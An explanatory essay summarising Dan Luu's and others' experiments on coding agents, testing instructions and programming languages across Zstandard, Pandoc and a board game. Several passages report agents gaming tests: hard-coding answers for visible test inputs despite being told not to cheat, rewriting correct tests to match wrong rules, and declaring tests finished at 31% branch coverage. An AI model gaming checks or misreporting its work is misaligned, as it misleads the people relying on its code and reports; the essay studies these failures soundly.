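Clearing the context removes the conversation but leaves the code. Suppose an agent misunderstands the order in which Zstandard stores bits, then writes half a decoder and a dozen tests based on that mistake. The next agent doesn't inherit the faulty reasoning, but it finds code and tests that are consistent with each other, so it has little reason to suspect either. It may also have no record of what the last agent tried.

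The Ralph loop also did badly on *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 112 long programming tasks. It completed 7.84% of tasks, compared with 17.65% for Claude Code's goal mode and 20.59% for Codex's. Li and colleagues say these figures describe particular configurations. The runs also don't seem to have covered the same number of tasks. Claude's dynamic workflows, which give parts of the job to separate agents with narrower contexts, had the best result, 24.11%, so a fresh context is not harmful in itself.

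Compaction can also work better than Huntley feared. In OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations, with Sol producing roughly a sixth as many tokens. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and solving puzzles is quite different from writing a decoder.

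### Starting again from nothing

When an agent writes bad code, Luu suggests having it start again from scratch, which has often given him better results than asking for changes. Michael Malis, who is rewriting the Postgres database in Rust, has noticed the same. Because runs vary so much, Luu also suggests making several attempts and keeping the best one.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared ways of spending extra effort on 500 real bug reports. They used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, which is much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

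| Method | Bugs fixed | Total agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 |
| Checking and revising its own fix | 36.8% | 189,371 |
| Independent retries | 44.2% | 130,564 |
| Eight attempts | 46.8% | 275,943 |
| Search guided by before-and-after tests | 52.8% | 132,697 |

When asked to check its own work, the agent took more than four times as many steps as in a single attempt but fixed no more bugs. Between 78% and 85% of the checks led to no change in the code. Independent retries did better with fewer steps, which supports Luu's preference for starting again.

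Making more attempts helps much less if the agent writes poor tests, because it needs them to choose the best attempt. On 270 of the bugs, eight attempts included a correct fix 46.7% of the time, but the model chose a correct one only 33.5% of the time using its own tests. The most successful method in the table ran each test on both the original and the repaired code, and did not count tests that passed on both.

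### Thirty ways to ask for a decoder

In a September 2026 essay, Luu looked at whether a simple instruction could make agents test better. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol the Zstandard task again, this time only in Rust, and added a short phrase such as "Use test-driven development" or "Use Lean 4". He compared 26 prompts, including one with no extra instruction, and four skills. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent can open when it seems relevant.

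Each of the 30 conditions had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at xhigh, for 4,800 runs in all. Xhigh is two levels above medium and, unlike ultra, uses a single agent by default. The score was the share of runs in which the program passed every hidden test.

The table explains ten of the conditions and gives their places in Luu's order of correctness, with 1 as the best.

| Instruction | What it means | Place |
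|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | State a rule that should always hold, and generate many inputs to look for an exception | 2 |
| "Make no mistakes" | A joke that many people have tried | 6 |
| None | The agent decides how to test | 9 |
| Fuzzing | Feed the program random or damaged input | 15 |
| Mutation testing | Break the code on purpose to see whether the tests notice | 17 |
| Test-driven development | Write a failing test first, and then the code that makes it pass | 24 |
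| QuickCheck | Use a well-known library for property-based testing | 25 |
| Lean 4 | Use a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs | 26 |
| Differential testing | Give several implementations the same input and compare the results | 28 |
| Verus | Use a tool that proves that Rust code matches its specification | 30 |

Luu warns against reading much into the order, and chance could produce a good deal of it. If all 30 conditions had the same true success rate of 50%, the highest score after 160 runs each would still be about 8 percentage points above the average.

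QuickCheck is a tool for property-based testing, but the instruction to use QuickCheck and the instruction to use property-based testing ranked 23 places apart. Every agent that Luu told to use property-based testing chose the proptest library instead of QuickCheck. Proptest reduces a failing input to a simpler one that still fails, which sometimes helped agents find a bug. Of the 160 QuickCheck agents, 63 checked only one property. The choice of library may have caused the gap, or the QuickCheck agents may have been unlucky, but in either case a method's name is a poor predictor of how well an agent will use it.

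Luu had guessed that test-driven development would do worse than average (55% confidence) and that formal methods, which use mathematical proofs or models, would not do better (52%). Both guesses were right, though the agents used formal methods so badly that the result is weak evidence about the methods. He was 95% sure that "Make no mistakes" would not beat giving no instruction. That instruction scored slightly higher, but he found its runs indistinguishable from the others and counts this guess as correct too.

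### Tests that a wrong program can pass

Agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a superficial use of whatever method Luu named. Agents using Lean 4 proved facts about arithmetic that had little to do with the likely bugs. None of the agents told to use differential testing wrote two complete implementations. When they wrote a part twice, they made the same mistake both times.

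Many tests used inputs that were too simple. Agents often got the order of the bits backwards, then tested the program with data that reads the same in both directions. For example, a program that wrongly reverses its input passes a test on `abba` but fails on `abcd`. Zstandard can split Huffman-coded text into four streams, with a short table showing where each begins. Some agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up could still pass.

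Another common mistake was in a formula for the number of copy instructions in a block:

```rust
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00   // correct
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00   // wrong
```

The symbol `|` combines the bits of two numbers instead of adding them. If both bytes are 0, both versions give 32,512. If `byte2` is 1, the first gives 32,768 and the second still gives 32,512. Luu told some agents to use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical or arithmetic statements can all be true. Those agents proved facts about this calculation but still wrote the wrong version.

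Random inputs didn't help much either, because most of them are not valid Zstandard files and the program rejects them immediately. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing agents generated random input with a realistic structure, but 5 of those found real bugs. Fuzzing can therefore help an agent find bugs, but a one-word instruction rarely leads to that result.

Asking agents to audit their finished code had mixed results. Of the 152 agents that did an audit, 151 said they had found a problem and changed something. Asking for an audit scored best at xhigh effort but below average at medium effort, and agents often repeated their original mistake in the audit. By contrast, Mohsin and colleagues' weaker model usually changed nothing.

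*SCATE* (2026), a paper on test generation, describes the same weakness. Agents tend to test simple methods and avoid complicated logic, even when a user tells them to cover as much code as possible. In one example, an agent reported that its tests were finished when they covered only 31% of the branches, the alternative paths through the code.

### Test-driven development

In February 2026, Willison recommended the short instruction "Use red/green TDD" to get better results from a coding agent. It tells the agent to start with a test that fails (red) and then write the code that makes it pass (green). In Luu's experiment, a similar instruction changed what agents did but made the programs worse. It also did poorly when he had agents implement IMAP, a protocol for reading email.

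Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests. In 67 of the 160 runs they had a failing test before they did much real coding, which never happened without the instruction. Few, though, followed the method closely enough to add one small test and one small piece of code at a time. Agents given the instruction were also more likely to fail the hidden test on the four streams, because more of their own tests used easy cases. Yossi Kreinin, who commented on a draft, suggested that someone who writes tests before the code knows less about which parts will be difficult. Luu also considered whether mentioning test-driven development leads agents to write many small, weak tests, but this wouldn't explain why the Verus agents made the same mistake.

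Test-driven development has done better when software enforces it. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) had agents build 20 web applications under several test-driven workflows, and every workflow beat the plain version of the same agent. The workflows still needed a competent tester, and the model Qwen3.5 gave unreliable feedback in that role. *TDD-Agent* (2026) also beat the methods it was compared with by revising code and tests together, but many of its remaining failures came from tests that missed a hidden defect. These systems do much more than add a sentence to a prompt, so their success doesn't contradict Luu's result, but it does make his result weak evidence against test-driven development in general.

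Luu wonders why AI companies haven't trained their models to test well. Mohsin and colleagues tried something similar. They deliberately broke programs and rewarded the model for tests that caught the broken versions. Before training, the median test contained no assertions, the lines that check a result, so it could not reject anything. Afterwards it contained 11. The share of bugs fixed at the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%, compared with 39.6% when the reward depended only on correct fixes.

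### What the skills cost

The official skill for Hegel, another property-based testing library, raised the cost of a run by 26% at medium and 41% at xhigh without improving the programs. The skill and its Rust guide contain more than 20,000 tokens, which the model reread at many later steps. Rereading added 16% at medium and 18% at xhigh, even though nearly all the reread tokens came from the cache. The rest of the increase came from extra work the agents did to follow the skill's instructions.

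These figures also give a rough idea of how much code length affects cost. If 20,000 extra tokens add 16% to the bill, the 6,150 tokens that an extremely compact language might save would lower it by about 5%, close to the earlier estimate of 4% for a $20 decoder.

The 160 agents given a popular skill from ECC, a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, scored almost as well as agents given no instruction. But 7 of the 160 never opened the skill and 9 opened it too late for it to matter much, and all 16 wrote perfect programs. The agents it did influence scored below average.

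The highest score went to a skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes. It told agents to think about likely mistakes before coding and to choose tests in which a right and a wrong reading of the specification give different results. It also told them to rework the risky parts in a fresh context, but they almost never did this. One agent correctly identified the order of the bits as a risk, worked it out again and audited its code, but still failed because its test input read the same forwards and backwards. Luu considers the skill a first draft, and its lead could be partly luck.

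### Comparing the effects with those of language

Luu's two Zstandard experiments use different scales. He compared languages by the average share of tests that each decoder passed, but compared testing instructions by counting only the programs that passed every test. A program that fails one test out of 34 scores 97% on the first scale and zero on the second. A ten-point gap between two languages therefore can't be compared with a ten-point gap between two instructions.

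Clojure's byte error is an exception, because Luu reported how many programs it broke. At most 10% of the Clojure decoders could have been perfect at medium effort, and at most 88% at ultra. Luu says no testing instruction did wildly better than the rest, so probably none made a difference that large. But the gap between medium and ultra comes from one mistake in one language, and most languages had much less to gain from ultra.

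Percentage changes in cost are easier to compare, though they come from different tasks and models. The Hegel skill's 41% change is about the same size as the language gap in Endoh's experiment, where a program cost 39% more in Go than in Ruby. The harness can also make a large difference. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in six harnesses, it completed 4.46% of their tasks in mini-swe-agent and 13.39% in Codex. Wu and colleagues compared languages using mini-swe-agent and Luu used Codex, so the harness may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

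## Rebuilding Pandoc and implementing a board game

Luu did not want to rely on Zstandard alone, so he also had agents rebuild the document converter Pandoc. This task was larger and presented differently, but again neither typing nor code compactness was strongly related to score or cost. He then tried a board game with confusing rules, and the agents failed at it in every language.

### What Pandoc does

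Pandoc can turn a web page into a Word file, or notes in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for formatting such as headings and emphasis) into a PDF. Its creator counts 51 input formats and 76 output formats, or 3,876 possible conversions (MacFarlane, *Twenty Years of Pandoc*, 2026).

Pandoc doesn't need 3,876 separate converters, because every conversion passes through the same kind of tree. A reader turns the input into a tree that describes the document's structure, and a writer turns the tree into the output format. With 51 readers and 76 writers, 127 parts cover every combination. Here is a short piece of Markdown with its tree and two possible outputs:

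```
Markdown:   *Hello* world

tree:       paragraph
                emphasis
                    "Hello"
                space
                "world"

HTML:       <p><em>Hello</em> world</p>
LaTeX:      \emph{Hello} world
```

Each step is simple for a sentence like this one. The work comes from the number of cases and the ways they combine, such as a list inside a footnote or a table cell that spans two rows. When a contributor redesigned Pandoc's tables to allow such cells, he had to modify every reader and writer. Pandoc's first version, from 2006, had about 3,000 lines of Haskell. The core packages now have 85,684, and including the libraries that exist mainly to support Pandoc roughly doubles the total.

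### The original benchmark

The task comes from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard in which agents rebuild 200 programs, ranging from small terminal tools to the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets a compiled program and its documentation but not the source code. It can run the program on any input and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can use any language, has no internet access and never sees the tests.

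A separate agent, which could see the source code, wrote the tests. It measured which lines of the original program the tests reached and kept adding tests for the rest, ending with a median of 770 per program. A checker flagged weak tests, including ones that accept either of two outcomes, a fault similar to the one Luu found in Endoh's benchmark. With the checker, the share of tests that a dummy program could pass fell from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the researchers deleted the remaining 3.7%.

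Pandoc has a difficulty rating of 3.1, in the medium group, but this is probably too low. The rating depends on the lines of code and the number of outside packages the program uses:

score = log₁₀(lines) + log₁₀(1 + packages) − 2

By MacFarlane's line count, Pandoc scores 2.9 without packages, so a rating of 3.1 can include hardly any. But Pandoc relies on many separate packages, including ones for equations, citations, syntax highlighting and zip files. Counting eleven packages would be enough to move it into the hard group. An agent without internet access has to write whatever its language doesn't provide, which may favor languages with large standard libraries.

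Agents' solutions are usually much shorter than the original programs, though. Among those that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals.

In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, the highest share of any model. Luu's agents used a newer model and had far more time. Yang and colleagues stopped each run after six hours, while most of Luu's ultra runs on Pandoc took more than 12 hours.

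### When agents choose the language

ProgramBench also provides some evidence about languages, because the agents could choose which one to use. They used Python in 36% of runs, Rust in 25% and Go in 20%, but the choice varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 wrote 79% of its solutions in Python, while Opus 4.7 wrote only 14% in it.

In a second experiment, the researchers told agents not to use the original program's language. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models, and hardly changed for the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may not reliably identify which language suits the task and their own abilities.

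The gain for GPT-5.4 is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. None of the 200 originals is mainly in Python, so the rule could have affected at most the 21% of GPT-5.4's solutions that were in other languages. If the 4.2% means percentage points and came entirely from changing language, those solutions must have gained an average of about 20 points. Chance or the change in instructions could explain at least part of the rise.

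### Luu's version and its results

Luu assigned the language himself. He gave the agents ProgramBench's materials and tests, then scored the finished programs on other, hidden tests. Having tests made the work closer to test-driven development than the Zstandard task, which gave agents a specification but no tests. An agent could convert a sample document, compare the output with the expected text, fix the difference and move on to the next failure.

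When Luu plotted cost against the score on the hidden tests, static languages did no better or worse as a group than dynamic ones, even on this much larger task. Dense languages had no general advantage either. Relatively obscure languages tended to do poorly, as they had with Zstandard.

Clojure did much better this time, largely because the byte error that had broken most of its Zstandard decoders seldom matters in a program that handles text. So one of the largest changes in results between the two tasks came from a detail of one language, though a reader could easily mistake the change for a general effect of dynamic typing or compact code.

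Assembly did much worse on Pandoc than on Zstandard, and its ultra runs took much longer than the 12 hours typical for other languages. Luu had expected this, since a human would also find Pandoc harder to write in assembly. A Zstandard decoder mostly moves bits and does arithmetic, which a processor's instructions do directly. A document converter needs trees, lists and pieces of text that grow and shrink, which an assembly programmer has to build by hand.

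As with Zstandard, the model has very likely seen Pandoc's source code. Pandoc is written in Haskell, so if agents had mostly recalled that code, they should have done clearly better in Haskell, but Luu found no sign that they did. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others that they apparently had memorized. Epoch AI thinks memorization did not dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped.

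### Other attempts to rebuild programs

Vals AI, which publishes model evaluations, had models rebuild command-line programs in five languages and scored the results on hidden tests. The table gives the scores of the six models with the highest averages. Python is the only dynamic language of the five.

| Model | Python | Java | Kotlin | Rust | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
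| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.5 | 76.6 | 68.1 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.8 | 59.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.4 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.5 | 55.7 | 62.6 | 56.8 | 60.8 |

The best language depended on the model. Python was the best for Claude Fable 5 and the worst for both GPT models. Gemini scored 21 points higher in Java than in Rust, while GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same in both. Averaged over the six models, the widest gap was between two static languages, Java at 68.0 and Rust at 62.0, with Python between them at 65.4. These figures agree with Luu's finding that typing doesn't determine the result, but they cover only one dynamic language and leave out cost.

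In one well-documented example from MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost all of gotree, a Go tool of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt the program in several languages, at costs between $100 and $400. That fourfold range includes differences between the two models and chance variation between runs, so the effect of language alone is probably smaller.

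### Code that fits only the visible tests

Luu needed the hidden tests because agents that could see all the tests wrote programs that did little well beyond passing them. Some agents wrote code that detected a particular test input and returned the expected output, even when he had told them not to cheat. Before he told them about the hidden tests, some agents passed every visible test with code he calls "uselessly brittle".

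Many cases were harder to judge than a copied answer. Some agents arranged their code around the structure of the tests but filled in each part with instructions that could handle many similar inputs. This invented example shows the difference:

```python
# Returns a stored answer for one test
if text == "*Hello* world":
    return "<p><em>Hello</em> world</p>"

# Converts any table, provided it has three columns
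if is_table(text) and count_columns(text) == 3:
    return convert_three_columns(text)
```

The first part is clearly cheating. The second does real work and would convert unseen three-column tables, but it fails on four-column ones. A programmer might write it as a first step and generalize it later, while an agent working only to pass the tests has no reason to continue. Luu found examples at every point between honest work and obvious cheating.

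Luu could have asked another model to decide which programs cheated, but he thinks this would add bias and random variation. ProgramBench supports his caution. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and had nine AI judges look for cheating in each run. For three of the models, a majority of the judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the tasks, usually because the agent had looked up the original source code, but the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. With hidden tests, nobody has to judge the agent's intentions, because a program that works only on the visible cases loses points whatever the agent meant to do.

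Luu first kept the hidden tests secret and told agents not to cheat. Some still cheated blatantly and did very badly on the hidden tests. When he then told agents that hidden tests would determine their score, their scores on the visible tests fell and their scores on the hidden tests rose substantially. At ultra effort, no agent passed all the visible tests in its first turn any more.

The sentence may have changed the agents' goal, so that writing general code seemed more worthwhile than special-casing the last few visible tests. Adding it was one of the easiest improvements in any of Luu's experiments, though he tried it only on Pandoc. Programmers can do the same by keeping some of their tests out of the agent's reach and telling it so. Luu doubts that a few more visible tests would solve the problem, but he thinks fuzzing or property-based testing might, because they produce inputs the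 agent can't know in advance.

Epoch AI went further in MirrorCode by telling agents outright to cheat. The original program isn't available during scoring, so an agent can't submit a program that secretly calls it. Scoring also runs separately from the agent's workspace. Epoch AI reports that, with these precautions and the hidden tests, no agent cheated successfully.

Without hidden tests, agents could reach 100% in every language by fitting the tests, making the languages look equally good even if they aren't. Storing answers can also take less work than writing a real converter, so a language in which agents cheat more may seem to require less work.

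### Memory errors in C and C++

Luu also had an agent briefly check the C and C++ versions of Pandoc for memory errors. It found them in every C program and in all but one of the C++ programs. A similar check of the Zstandard decoders had found none.

These errors arise because C lets a program read or write beyond the end of its data. Suppose a converter expects three columns in a table and prints each row like this:

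```c
for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++)
    write_cell(row[i]);
```

If the file breaks off after the second cell, `row[2]` refers to memory outside the row. The C program reads whatever is there, so it may crash, print nonsense or reveal data from elsewhere in the program. Ordinary Python or Rust code would stop with an error instead. One of Luu's C programs had a fault of this kind, which a truncated LaTeX table could trigger.

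C and C++ are statically typed, so static typing alone doesn't prevent the problem. The problem matters most when the converter runs on files from strangers, such as on a website that accepts uploads.

The scores and costs don't account for any of this. A test that converts a complete table passes even if a damaged one would make the program read the wrong memory. Luu found the errors with only tens of seconds of prompting, and he thinks agents could find and fix many of them without much human effort. But he expects the extra tokens to push the cost of the C and C++ versions well above that of the Rust version. He didn't carry out the repairs, so this is an estimate, but it is plausible because agents working in Rust have already spent tokens satisfying the compiler, which provides much of this safety.

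The comparison also leaves out maintenance, since Luu's agents never had to return to the programs they wrote. MacFarlane values Haskell because the compiler shows him everything he needs to update after a big change, whereas in Python or JavaScript he is afraid to make one. He doubts that he could have managed Pandoc in his spare time in C, Pascal, Ruby, JavaScript or TypeScript, a list that includes both static and dynamic languages. He bases this view on twenty years of work on the program.

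### Guards of Atlantis 2

Few programmers receive a specification as thorough as the one for Zstandard or as many tests as ProgramBench provides. For his third task, Luu wanted something closer to an ordinary request from a customer or colleague, which may be vague, contradictory or wrong. He chose the rules of a board game because the people who write them are rarely experts in writing specifications.

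The game had to be harder than Scout and Azul, two board games whose rules models could already implement at the first attempt. Guards of Atlantis 2 is a game for two teams with no luck. Each player moves one hero and attacks by playing cards, and the teams try to help their minions (units that no player directly controls) reach the enemy base, according to Tabletopia's *Guards of Atlantis II*.

To score the agents, Luu also needed a version of the game that he could trust. AI agents had already built one for him and his friends, using what he thinks was a month or two of his subscription's spare capacity to check and correct the rules. Pedro Oliveira had made another version by guiding an AI more closely. When they compared the two versions, they found about ten bugs in each.

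The agents received the official rules, an unofficial list of questions and answers, a clearer but incomplete summary, a book of opening moves, and comments from the game's Discord server. They scored about zero in every language.

One card shows what they were up against. The player attacks an adjacent unit, which can be a hero or a minion, and afterwards "may repeat once on a different enemy hero". The word "different" suggests that the first target was also a hero. On that reading, a player who attacks a minion doesn't get a second attack. The designer intended something else:

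| First target | Literal reading | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | May attack another hero | May attack another hero |
| Minion | No second attack | May attack a hero |

After players complained, the publisher added a note to the card explaining that they can repeat the attack even if the first target was a minion. Other cards with the same wording work the same way but lack the note, so a careful reader could easily conclude that the literal reading applies to them. The designer also insists that players follow the rules exactly as written, which is correct for many other cards.

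In code, the two readings differ by one condition:

```python
can_repeat = first_target.is_hero    # literal reading
can_repeat = True                    # intended rule
```

An agent can write either line in any language. Rust's compiler accepts both the right rule and the wrong one, because both give a valid yes or no. A more concise language saves a few tokens but doesn't help the agent choose the right rule. For that, the agent needs to know what the designer meant, and much of that information is scattered across Discord discussions.

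More work didn't reliably solve the problem either. When the agents building Luu's own version noticed that two rules conflicted, they would change one to match the other. Sometimes they changed the correct rule, then rewrote a correct test to match the mistake. After a while they were only changing which rules were wrong. A static type checker could not have caught this, and neither could the agents' own tests once the agents had edited them.

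The scores are too close to zero to rank the languages, but they suggest that on a task like this, a clearer specification would help far more than a different language. Luu believes agents could easily implement a much more complex game if its rules were clear. A better experiment would use a game whose rules are confusing enough to cause mistakes but not near-total failure. He thinks it would be feasible to prepare tens or even hundreds of games and pick the suitable ones.

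## What Luu concluded, and the flaws in the experiments

The board game gave no usable scores, so Luu based his conclusions about languages on Zstandard and Pandoc. He had shared his guesses with friends before he looked at the results, which made it harder to decide afterwards that the outcome had been obvious.

| Guess | Confidence | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The general claim for dynamic languages won't hold | 95% | Seems correct |
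| A dense, unusual language like J won't have an advantage | 98% | Seems correct |
| Static languages will do somewhat better at ultra effort | 60% | Probably incorrect |
| Dynamic languages do better on small projects, but static ones overtake them as projects grow (draft reader) | Not given | Not supported |

Luu's three percentages add up to 2.53, so a person whose confidence matched their accuracy would expect to get two or three of these guesses right, and Luu got two. Three guesses are too few to judge anyone's forecasting, and the two correct ones overlap because J is both dynamic and extremely compact.

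At ultra effort, static languages took more of the better places on Zstandard, as Luu had guessed, but had no clear lead on Pandoc. He thought there was too little information to settle whether the guess was right, but said he would call it incorrect if he had to choose.

Static languages did not do substantially better on Pandoc than on the much smaller Zstandard task, which counts against the draft reader's guess. But the two tasks also differ in many ways besides size. A better test would be to have agents write the same document converter for two formats, then ten, then fifty, and see whether the languages' ranking changed.

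### What two tasks can refute

Luu first answers the question of what it all means with "Who knows?" He is more definite about the claim he set out to test, calling it "maybe at best vaguely directionally true".

If dynamic languages were cheaper on 90% of large tasks, the chance that two tasks picked at random would both be exceptions would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they were cheaper on only 60%, the chance would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Two exceptions are therefore strong evidence against a rule that holds nearly everywhere, but weak evidence against a slight tendency. Luu's evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because he didn't pick his tasks at random and the medium-effort results on Zstandard partly agreed with the claim.

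Ranking the languages would take far more tasks, because even similar tasks can give opposite results. Luu had seen this when he tested caveman mode on two tasks, in which agents had to speed up either compression or decompression in the program bzip2. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he estimated a 96% chance that caveman mode led to faster programs on one task and a 17% chance on the other. Repeating a task many times reduces the effect of luck, but it can't show what would have happened on a different task.

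Luu applies the same standard to other people's benchmarks. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, he examined DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that people often cite to show which model is better. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 57 tasks, lost on 22 and tied on 34. Of the 79 tasks that separated the models, only four were in Rust, the one language among them that Luu often uses with agents, and only one of those four resembled his own work. He concluded that the overall score was meaningless to him. By the same reasoning, a programmer can't choose a language from the results of the two tasks in the language experiments.

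When Luu looked into why a language got a particular score, he usually found some quirk, such as the byte error in Clojure. Codex also keeps calling Cargo, Rust's build tool, with the wrong arguments. It corrects the mistake at once, but on Luu's own projects the repeated corrections took noticeable time until he added instructions for using Cargo. The delay counts against Rust in a benchmark, although a few lines of instructions can remove most of it.

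He also worries that people will use his results to promote their favorite language. After he compared how often open-source projects had broken builds, someone involved with a high-scoring language (Scala, he recalls) cited its ranking as a victory. But a project whose developers all work directly on the main version will have more broken builds than one that tests changes before adding them, whatever language it uses.

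Luu checked two other common beliefs against his data, and both appeared to be false on his two tasks. One is that agents write poor PHP because models have so much bad PHP code to learn from. The other is that programmers should now choose a powerful language like Haskell, because agents make rewriting code so easy.

### Popular languages did somewhat better

On both tasks, agents tended to score higher, cost less and finish sooner in more popular languages. Luu describes the correlation on Zstandard as weak to moderate, but doesn't give a figure or show the plot. If the correlation were 0.4, popularity would account for 0.4², or 16%, of the variation between languages. Luu considers these results weak support for choosing a popular language.

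The obvious explanation is that models have seen more code in popular languages. AI companies probably also create more practice tasks for those languages, which tend to have more mature tools. Some of the obscure languages, such as J and Factor, are also strange, and a few such languages at the bottom of the ranking could produce much of the correlation.

Other research on training data is mixed. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites an early evaluation of GitHub's Copilot in which correctness closely followed how common each language was in the training data. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem* (2026) tested four models on short problems and found a less regular pattern. The models solved an average of 79% of the problems in Python and Java, and in several cases did about as well in much less common languages such as Lua, Haskell and Racket. They averaged 9%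 in Gleam and MoonBit, which have hardly any public code.

These results would make sense if a model needs a certain amount of code to learn a language and gains much less from more code after that. Popularity would then matter a great deal for a brand-new language but very little in a choice between Java and Haskell. However, the models had to answer without examples or further training, and they included the much older GPT-4o. A current agent that can read the documentation and the compiler's messages may do far better in Gleam.

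*A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found no positive correlation between a language's popularity and how well models write it, and suggests that the quality and variety of the training data may matter more. Its example is a Qwen model that solved 2.35% of the tasks in PHP and 2.05% in Java at the first attempt, but a difference between scores this close to zero means very little.

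*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) looked at perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the tokens in a piece of code. Across 14 languages, a language's share of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model did not reliably predict its perplexity. JavaScript had the largest share but middling perplexity, while Java had a large share and low perplexity. But code can be predictable because it is repetitive, and a model may still write faulty programs in a language it predicts well.

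The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with more code in one language the second time and everything else unchanged. Luu could only compare languages that differ in many ways at once.

### Faults in the setup

Luu had coding agents set up the experiments, and every time he spent a minute looking for faults, he found at least one. He thinks he had more than 100 faults fixed in the Zstandard experiment, counting a fault once for each language it affected, and expects that more remain. The table gives some examples.

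| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing tools | Rust agents had no code formatter and no Clippy, which warns about common mistakes |
| Arbitrary rules | The instructions told Haskell agents not to use bytestring, a standard library for handling raw bytes |
| Old software | Zig agents had version 0.10, which was several years old |
| Uneven help | Agents in some languages started with code that helped with the decoder |
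| Wrong information | The assembly instructions listed a debugger that didn't work |
| Unclear instructions | Agents in some languages set up their programs in a reasonable way that failed at scoring |

Luu fixed the faults he knew about, but similar ones may have affected the final results. Rust, Haskell and Zig are all static, but he says that most languages had odd restrictions of some kind, so it is unclear whether any remaining faults hurt static languages more.

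Even if the faults favored neither group, they could hide a small difference between static and dynamic languages. Suppose static languages really score 2 points higher on average, and undiscovered faults move each language's score up or down by about 5 points. With ten languages in each group, the uncertainty in the gap between the two averages is:

5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 2.2 points

Faults in a language's setup could easily hide or reverse the real gap of 2 points. More runs wouldn't help, because every run in that language has the same faults. They would be much less likely to hide a 2.6-fold difference in cost, so Luu's results are better evidence against a large effect of typing than against a small one.

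Luu mentions that people at the software-testing company Antithesis have borrowed methods that ecologists use for rare species to estimate how many faults remain. If an ecologist sees most of the species in a survey only once, the survey probably missed many more. Luu thought such estimates were unnecessary when he was finding a new fault every minute.

Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for AI, told Luu that he spends a huge amount of time reading the logs of his own tests. In his experience, agents that write tests for other agents often give away the answer or add distracting instructions. Luu guesses that bringing his own experiments up to a standard he likes would take at least ten times the work he had put in.

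He also tested every language with only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in one harness. In Vals AI's tests, the best language changed from model to model, so Luu's languages might have ranked differently with another company's model. At ultra effort, many Zstandard scores were too close to the maximum to separate the languages well.

Luu hasn't published the code for his experiments. He feels he should, but says it is a mess and he doesn't know when he'll have time to clean it up. Outsiders therefore can't check his experiments the way he checked Endoh's benchmark, where he found the wrong path only by going through the files Endoh had made public.

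He somewhat regrets comparing languages, since he thinks comparing ways of testing would have been much less work. His September experiment on testing instructions used only Rust, which avoided the problem of treating many languages equally.

### Readers' objections

On Hacker News, several readers thought that Luu had overlooked a clear winner. One wrote that Python "obviously comes out on top" in a chart and that not mentioning this discredited the essay. The reader later added that they had misread the chart and that the best language was F#, which is statically typed.

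Others also saw Python at or near the top of most comparisons, and one noted that it took slightly less time and fewer tokens than Rust on both tasks. Python did well on two very different tasks, which is a point in its favor. But even if 20 languages all had the same true average, the highest score would typically be almost two standard errors above it by luck alone. Python was also the worst of five languages for both GPT models in Vals AI's tests. Luu's data gives a programmer who already likes Python no reason to switch, but Python's results are weak evidence about dynamic typing, because F#, which is statically typed, did about as well.

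Another reader thought agents might be translating memorized solutions, which would make the languages look more alike than they are on new work.

Luu's data can't rule this out, but Haskell had no clear advantage on Pandoc and Clojure had byte errors, which suggests that memory was not enough. One reader asked Claude whether it could write a decoder in Python from memory, and it answered that the structure would be right but the program would not decode a real file. However, a model's description of its own abilities is weak evidence.

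Some readers also found it unrealistic to cut agents off from the internet. One noted that version 11 of .NET, Microsoft's platform for C# and F#, will include Zstandard, so a decoder will take about one line of code. Luu cut off access to prevent cheating and to make his tasks resemble the many real problems that have no ready-made solution online. His results therefore apply to code that an agent has to write itself. When a good library exists, having it available probably matters more than any difference he measured.

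Several readers cared more about what happens after the first version. One called the tokens for a single build "completely irrelevant" and wanted to count the errors that result when agents add substantial features to a substantial project in each language. Luu agrees that this is an open question and says he would like to know the costs of fixing bugs and maintaining programs.

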